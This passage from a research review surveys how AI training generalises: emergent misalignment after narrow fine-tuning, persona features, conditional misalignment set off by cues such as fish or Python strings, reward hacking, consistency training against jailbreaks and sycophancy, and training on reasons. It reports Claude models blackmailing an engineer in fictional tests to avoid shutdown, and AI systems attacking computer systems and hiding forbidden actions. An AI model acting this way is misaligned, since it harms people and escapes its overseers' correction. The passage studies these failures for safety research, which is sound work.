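| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

Difficulty was the main exception, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult. As a control, Wynn and colleagues replaced the similarity scores with ones based only on the length of each description. Over 1,000 rounds with new actions, the program then chose 438 actions with a morality rating below 50, compared with 18 when it used people's similarity judgments.

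The evidence is more mixed on whether human-like similarities also make the learning phase safer. When the program was learning morality, more human-like scores correlated with better choices on average (0.36), but also with slightly more choices rated below 50 (0.14). According to Wynn and colleagues, the extra bad choices were just below the cut-off, while seriously bad ones became rarer.

The new actions came from the same list as the old ones, so they were fairly familiar. When nine chat models chose actions directly, they nearly always avoided immoral ones, so representing similarity as humans do made little difference (0.10). The experiment therefore supports only the claim that values extend to cases the learner represents as similar to known ones. It does not test cases like deleting a copied mind, where people themselves may disagree about what is similar.

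### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training sometimes affects behaviour in situations with no obvious similarity to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

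In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same areas did not have this effect.

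The effect also occurs with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, rather than learning to copy bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding inaccurate answers made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned in several areas. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has.

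The effect also occurs in small models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. A very small change to a single weight matrix was enough to cause the effect.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

To find the representation involved, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Steering with ten of them had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

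The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts meant to make a chatbot play such a character. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments.

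Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because doing so makes the training answers more probable. That character also lies, threatens and breaks the law, so those behaviours become more likely too.

Later work supports much of this account:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.
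- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compares their effects with those of random directions. This is better evidence of a pre-existing cause than finding the directions in a model that is already misaligned. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Soligo and colleagues, that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction.

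Still, no single feature explains all the behaviour. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

### How robust the effect is

Many studies of emergent misalignment use fewer than 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten. The reported rates of misalignment also depend heavily on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the threshold.

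In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and removed test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misconduct. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct often misbehaved in quite different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

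*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. But much of this quick recovery came from a difference in answer length. When lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper also finds only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of misalignment.

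This does not refute the persona account, since steering changed behaviour directly in several models, but it raises doubts about how easily good training reverses the effect. Wang and colleagues had found that training on 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%, and 120 examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Differences in style between the training sets might explain part of the reduction, which may also be limited to the kinds of question they tested.

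### Misconduct that returns in certain contexts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether ordinary training data removes emergent misalignment or only hides it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. On ordinary questions, the model gave no misaligned answers. When the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, some answers were misaligned:

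| Question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |

The model's misaligned answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so it had learned to do more than poison fish dishes. Its accuracy on a general test of truthfulness did not fall.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment on ordinary questions stayed below 0.4%. But when the prompt asked for the answer in the format of a Python string, misalignment was 25.0% with that mixture and 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, misalignment on the Python-string prompts was 43.3% with 90% insecure code and 31.2% with 20%.

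The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on good conversations. A few hundred good examples can restore good behaviour on ordinary questions, but even after 10,000 good conversations, models could pass the ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled a coding task.

The cues that trigger misaligned behaviour can be superficial. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that learning it is less likely to make the model misaligned in general. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but prompts similar in form to the added instruction brought it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but still present when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

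In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found a related problem in more realistic training. They studied a model that had learned to reward hack, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model carries out work instead of just answering questions. Dubiński and colleagues count this as another case of conditional misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed up this work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), and report some emergent misalignment outside a company's production training as well.

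### Evidence from deployed models

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team takes a similar view of current models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgment from people who can examine the models directly, not an experimental measurement.

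Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After investigating several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The earlier tests failed to cover some important situations, but this does not show whether the behaviour came from poor generalisation or from something that training had directly encouraged. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had decreased in successive models, and suspects that better training environments were the reason.

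Good conduct sometimes carries over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are new tests of known problems, so the result is compatible with Lindsey's assessment. A method can make a model less deceptive across several benchmarks and still miss a kind of deception that none of them includes. In some experiments, good conduct has also carried over to quite different situations when models were trained on the reasons for it.

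### How a broad feature can have narrow triggers

Training on insecure code changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere, but training on good conversations may improve it only in some contexts. Both findings can be true if a single character feature affects many kinds of behaviour, but the model learns case by case when that feature should be active.

A toy model makes this clearer. Let the activity of a harmful character feature be

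c = b − v·s,

where b is the level that harmful training produces, s is how closely the prompt resembles the good training examples, and v is how strongly the model has learned to suppress the feature in such contexts. Suppose that misconduct appears when c is above 0.5.

| Training | b | v | Ordinary question (s = 1) | Coding format (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
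| Insecure code and good conversations | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A model trained on insecure code alone misbehaves in both contexts. Adding good conversations to the training stops the misconduct on ordinary questions, but the model still misbehaves when a prompt uses the coding format. In the second row, the feature also remains slightly active on ordinary questions without causing misconduct there. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that when only 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

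This arrangement would resemble a union over cases, with contexts in place of views of a dog. Several contexts would excite or suppress one feature, which would then influence many behaviours. The arrangement also resembles shard theory's claim that values are most active in situations like those in which they formed. But nobody has traced the weights between contextual cues and the toxic persona feature, so the comparison with the dog-head circuit is a hypothesis.

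The same results would also fit a model in which the harmful feature is normally inactive and coding cues excite it:

c = w·k,

where k is how strongly the prompt resembles the harmful training examples. With w = 0.8, the activity is 0 for an ordinary question and 0.8 for the coding format. The difference matters for a prompt that resembles neither the good nor the harmful examples. In the first toy model, nothing suppresses the harmful feature there, so the model misbehaves. In the second, nothing excites it, so the model behaves well.

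The existing experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, because their safe prompts look like good conversations and their trigger prompts look like the harmful data. The agent tasks in Anthropic's study do not distinguish between them either, because they differed from the chat-style safety training but may have resembled the tasks on which the model learned to cheat.

### How to test the explanations

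Another account is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, instead of making it adopt a harmful one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the original model's questionnaire answers for each of many characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, losing that ability would not be necessary for the assistant to become harmful.

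A model might also infer an intention from the training data. Insecure code suggests a malicious assistant if the user wanted safe code, but not if the user asked for flawed code for teaching. The original study found no emergent misalignment when the requests stated an educational purpose, which supports this account. However, Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same training when the test questions contained cues from those requests. A stated purpose may therefore limit where the misalignment appears without preventing it.

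The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Good training suppresses a shared harmful feature in familiar contexts | The feature becomes active on prompts unlike either kind of training data |
| Cues from the harmful data excite a shared feature | The feature stays inactive on such prompts |
| Each context has its own harmful feature | Suppressing one feature stops the misconduct for only some cues |
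| The model loses the ability to keep characters apart | Preserving that ability prevents the misconduct |
| Differences in length or style cause the effect | The effect disappears when good and bad answers match in these respects |

More than one explanation could be partly right. It would be useful to train one model to misbehave in response to two unrelated cues, such as fish and Python strings, and to behave well otherwise. Researchers could then train away the misbehavior for Python strings only. If the fish cue still worked, the model would have learned the two cues separately. Suppressing the toxic persona feature would then show whether both cues act through it.

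The same approach could test whether good conduct carries over to new situations. Researchers could train a model to be honest in two kinds of conversation, look for a feature that became more active in both, and record its activity during an agent task that resembles neither. If the model deceived someone while the feature was inactive, activating it by steering would show whether the model already had a broad representation of honesty that the new context did not activate.

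## Ways to cover missing cases, and what each has achieved

When a model fails in situations that its training left out, developers can add examples of those situations. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

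### More varied training data

Kutasov and colleagues filled part of the gap without writing any new dilemmas. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, leaving the request itself unchanged. The tools were of no use for the request, but the model still improved somewhat faster on tests that required it to act. Perhaps it had learned to behave well when a prompt looked like plain chat, and the additions made that cue less reliable.

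Varied training data also helped with detecting truth. A single probe trained on all of Ying and colleagues' domains worked in every one of them, but this is little evidence that it would work in a domain that nobody thought to include.

Suppose moral cases differ in 20 respects, each with two possible values. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and a large dataset could contain them all. But if cases also differ in a 21st respect that nobody noticed, and every training example has the same value for it, the dataset covers only half of the possible cases, and adding more examples with that value doesn't cover the other half.

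### Learning how cases vary

Zhou and colleagues found that image classifiers were less invariant on rarer classes, and tried to create the missing variety automatically. In their method, generative invariance transfer, they first train a network to turn one image into other plausible versions of it, such as the same traffic sign in different light. This network does not receive the image's class, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to any class. They then use it to transform images from the rare classes while training the classifier, keeping the labels the same.

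The table shows accuracy averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The baseline is a strong training method for unequal class sizes.

| Images | Without the generated versions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters, varied stroke thickness | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| Japanese characters, varied background | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Traffic signs | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 76.7% | 78.8% |
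| Photographs, 100 classes | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 20.5% | 22.0% |

The method did not improve results on a collection of 8,142 species, perhaps because the generator was not powerful enough to vary the pictures without changing the species. Zhou and colleagues also left rotation out of this experiment because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned it. Flawed generated images can also lower accuracy. With a simpler training method, accuracy on traffic signs was 75.2% when only classes with few images received generated versions, but 66.2% when all classes did.

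The generator can only spread variation that appears somewhere in the data. If no sign in the collection has snow on it, the generator has no examples of how snow changes a sign's appearance.

A language model could vary moral examples in a similar way, such as by moving a dispute from a courtroom to a kitchen. But Zhou and colleagues' method relies on changes that affect every class in the same way, and they expect changes specific to one class to need a different approach. Many changes to moral examples are specific to one class. A false statement is acceptable in poker because the other players have agreed to it, but a witness who lies under oath commits perjury even if the defendant agreed to the lie. A generator that learned the effect of agreement from games would produce mislabelled examples about testimony.

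### Training for invariance and sensitivity together

This extra variety shows a network more cases, but it doesn't directly indicate which differences matter. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) added that information when training models to control a simulated robot arm. The arm has to put an object on a plate while other objects clutter the table.

For each camera image o, the researchers made two variants. In o₁ they changed the background and removed the clutter, so the robot should act as before. In o₂ they moved or turned the target object, so the robot should act differently. If π(o) is the model's probability distribution over actions, training minimises

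L = L_task + α D(π(o), π(o₁)) − β min(c, D(π(o), π(o₂))),

averaged over many images. L_task is the usual loss for the task, D is the KL divergence, and α and β set the strength of the two added terms. The cap c stops the model from lowering its loss indefinitely by making its actions more and more different.

The last term guards against over-invariance. Suppose the robot can only reach left or right, the cup starts on the left, and o₂ shows it on the right. With α = β = 1 and c = 2, two possible models compare as follows:

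| Model | Chance of reaching left: o, o₁, o₂ | Invariance term | Sensitivity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the picture | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the cup | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | −1.76 | −1.76 |

The invariance term alone cannot separate the two models, because a model that ignores everything is perfectly invariant. The sensitivity term favours the model that follows the cup. The task loss also does, but less directly, because it depends on whether an attempt succeeds, not on which part of the picture mattered.

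Peng and colleagues tested a robot model called π0.5 with unfamiliar table textures, lighting, object positions and clutter. Its average success rate was 46.3% after standard training, 48.0% with the sensitivity term, 58.9% with the invariance term and 62.9% with both. Some of the benefit extended to lighting, which the researchers had not varied in either kind of variant. Success under unfamiliar lighting rose from 28.5% to 51.7% with both terms.

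In another experiment, the researchers made o₁ by moving the camera instead. The training angles ran from 0 to 20 degrees.

| Camera angle | Standard training | With both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20° (average) | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| 24° | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| 28° | 20.6% | 32.9% |

The added terms helped outside the training range, but the success rate at 24 degrees was still little more than half the average within it. The first row is an average, so part of that difference may already exist at 20 degrees. This resembles Perin and Deny's results with rotated digits, where networks handled a missing pose only if it was close enough to familiar ones.

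The simulator made the method easy to apply by recording which pixels belonged to the target object. Nothing comparable marks the words that matter in a moral case. The sensitivity term also rewards any change in behaviour, including a change to the wrong action. A model trained on pairs of cases with and without consent would still need correct verdicts to learn which case in each pair was wrong.

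### Consistency training for language models

Developers can build a symmetry into an image classifier's architecture, but rewording a sentence is not as simple an operation as rotating a picture. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for imposing consistency on a language model's answers instead. They note that built-in symmetries have often brought limited gains compared with using larger models and more data.

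In their framework, sycophancy is a failure of invariance, because the user's opinion changes the answer to a factual question when it should not. Learning a new fact requires equivariance, since answers that depend on that fact should change to match.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. The researchers recorded the model's answer to a plain prompt, then added a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion to the prompt and trained the model to give its original answer anyway, so nobody had to write the correct answers. A second version trained the model to match its original activations instead of its original words.

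With Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers reduced the success of jailbreaks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. Across two tests of each kind, the two versions compared as follows:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |

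Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. They expect adding examples of harmless requests would reduce unnecessary refusals. These examples would serve the same purpose as the sensitivity term in robot training.

Consistency training also preserves whatever the model does on the plain prompt, good or bad. Irpan and colleagues therefore used only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the plain request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in various ways and then applied seven consistency methods. Matching activations reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17, but increased sycophancy by 19. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to plain prompts, so training spread those answers to more prompts. Sycophancy increased mostly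 in base models. In models that had already been post-trained, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero.

Results are mixed for cues absent from training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that training against jailbreaks could also reduce sycophancy. Methods that matched answers also largely removed the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues had described, even when the researchers reworded the triggers. But methods that matched activations worsened another problem, in which a model's responses sound distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its answers.

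Greater consistency does not guarantee better moral judgement either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a model argue about dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded the arguments it judged best. Its verdicts became more decisive and stopped depending on the order of the options, but the user's views and the framing of the question could still influence them.

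### Treating moral consistency as equivariance

A more ambitious proposal is to build moral principles into a network's design, much as convolutional networks are designed to process a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. If a suspected embezzler's name should not affect the response, the network would respond the same way for every name, including names it had never seen. It could then learn a whole family of cases from one example, just as a convolutional network does not have to learn about an edge separately at every position. The idea is speculative, and nobody has shown how to build even one such principle into a language model.

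To use it, designers would need to know which changes leave a moral verdict the same. Existing models respond to some changes they should ignore. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories with no bearing on the decision, such as one about a foul smell, before simple moral choices. Unpleasant stories lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing the moral action by about 30 percentage points. Most of this drop came from adding any story at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did.

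Even in this experiment, the researchers had trouble deciding what was irrelevant. They removed stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief could excuse someone from their usual duties. Whether a change matters depends on the rest of the case, as holists about reasons would expect. For example, a person's age doesn't affect whether someone may steal from them, but it can affect whether they can consent to a contract.

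In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models each gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of ten scenarios. Their verdicts varied more when demographic details changed, though ten scenarios are too few for a precise comparison. Specifying a moral theory in the prompt did not prevent inconsistent verdicts on slightly varied scenarios in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026).

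Exact invariance has a further difficulty. If f(gx) = f(x) for every case x, then applying g any number of times also makes no difference:

f(gⁿx) = f(x).

This is what we want for rotations. But suppose x is the theft of £1,000 and g reduces the amount stolen by a penny. A penny hardly ever affects whether a theft is wrong, so invariance to g seems reasonable. After 100,000 steps, though, nobody has stolen anything, and a network that is exactly invariant to g would still give the same verdict. A network could avoid this by judging the theft slightly less serious at each step, but then someone has to decide how much each change should count.

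Pres and colleagues suggest that language models could judge whether two inputs call for consistent answers, which is often easier than producing the answers. This is reasonable when the inputs are paraphrases. For an unfamiliar moral case, though, the model would already need to be able to identify which details matter, and the training is supposed to teach that ability.

### Training on reasons

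Kutasov and colleagues instead tried training examples that explain why one action is better than another. They compared several training sets for Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of fictional test. In each, the model could pursue its goal through misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

Their first training set had about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well. For the second, they added instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons while writing the examples, then removed the instructions before training. The third, called "difficult advice", consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude advised users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The user faced the dilemma, and Claude had no tools and nothing to gain.

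| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of these, with reasons | 85 | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1% |

Training on difficult advice matched the best test-like training with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct, where test-like training did not improve results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same problem in practice. After Anthropic trained it on test-like scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

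In another set of experiments, the researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, many of which described the characters' reasons. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

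### A general concept or additional cases?

The strongest evidence that reasons matter comes from removing one step in producing the advice data. Claude normally rewrote each answer after reading the relevant section of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%, close to the original 22%. Both versions used the same kind of user dilemmas, so covering more situations cannot explain the difference.

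Reasons could help by removing ambiguities like the one in the poker example. An answer that mentions the other players' agreement favours the rule about agreement over the rule about cards, even though it describes the same case. This would also explain why examples of good conduct with little reasoning had so little effect, since a model can copy the conduct for many different reasons.

The training carried over from advising to acting and from chat to tool use, which are substantial changes of setting, but the moral problem stayed much the same. Both the advice and the tests involved someone who could reach a goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight. The advice also came from many sections of the constitution, so it may have covered the relevant principles quite thoroughly. We can't tell from these results how the model would treat a wrong that no section describes.

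The training may also have strengthened a good character instead of improving the model's moral concepts. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model then falls back on what it learned about AI systems from ordinary text, including science fiction. If so, the stories worked by changing what the model expects an AI system to do. Like the persona features behind emergent misalignment, this change would affect behavior broadly but still depend on cues such as a name.

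A stricter test would remove a whole kind of wrongdoing from the training. Researchers could delete every example, document and story involving threats or private information, keep the general principles, and then test for blackmail. But the model has read about blackmail in ordinary text and may only need a reason to apply what it knows. Researchers would therefore also need to test a newly invented form of misconduct, with verdicts agreed in advance, to see whether the reasons help with something the model has never read about.
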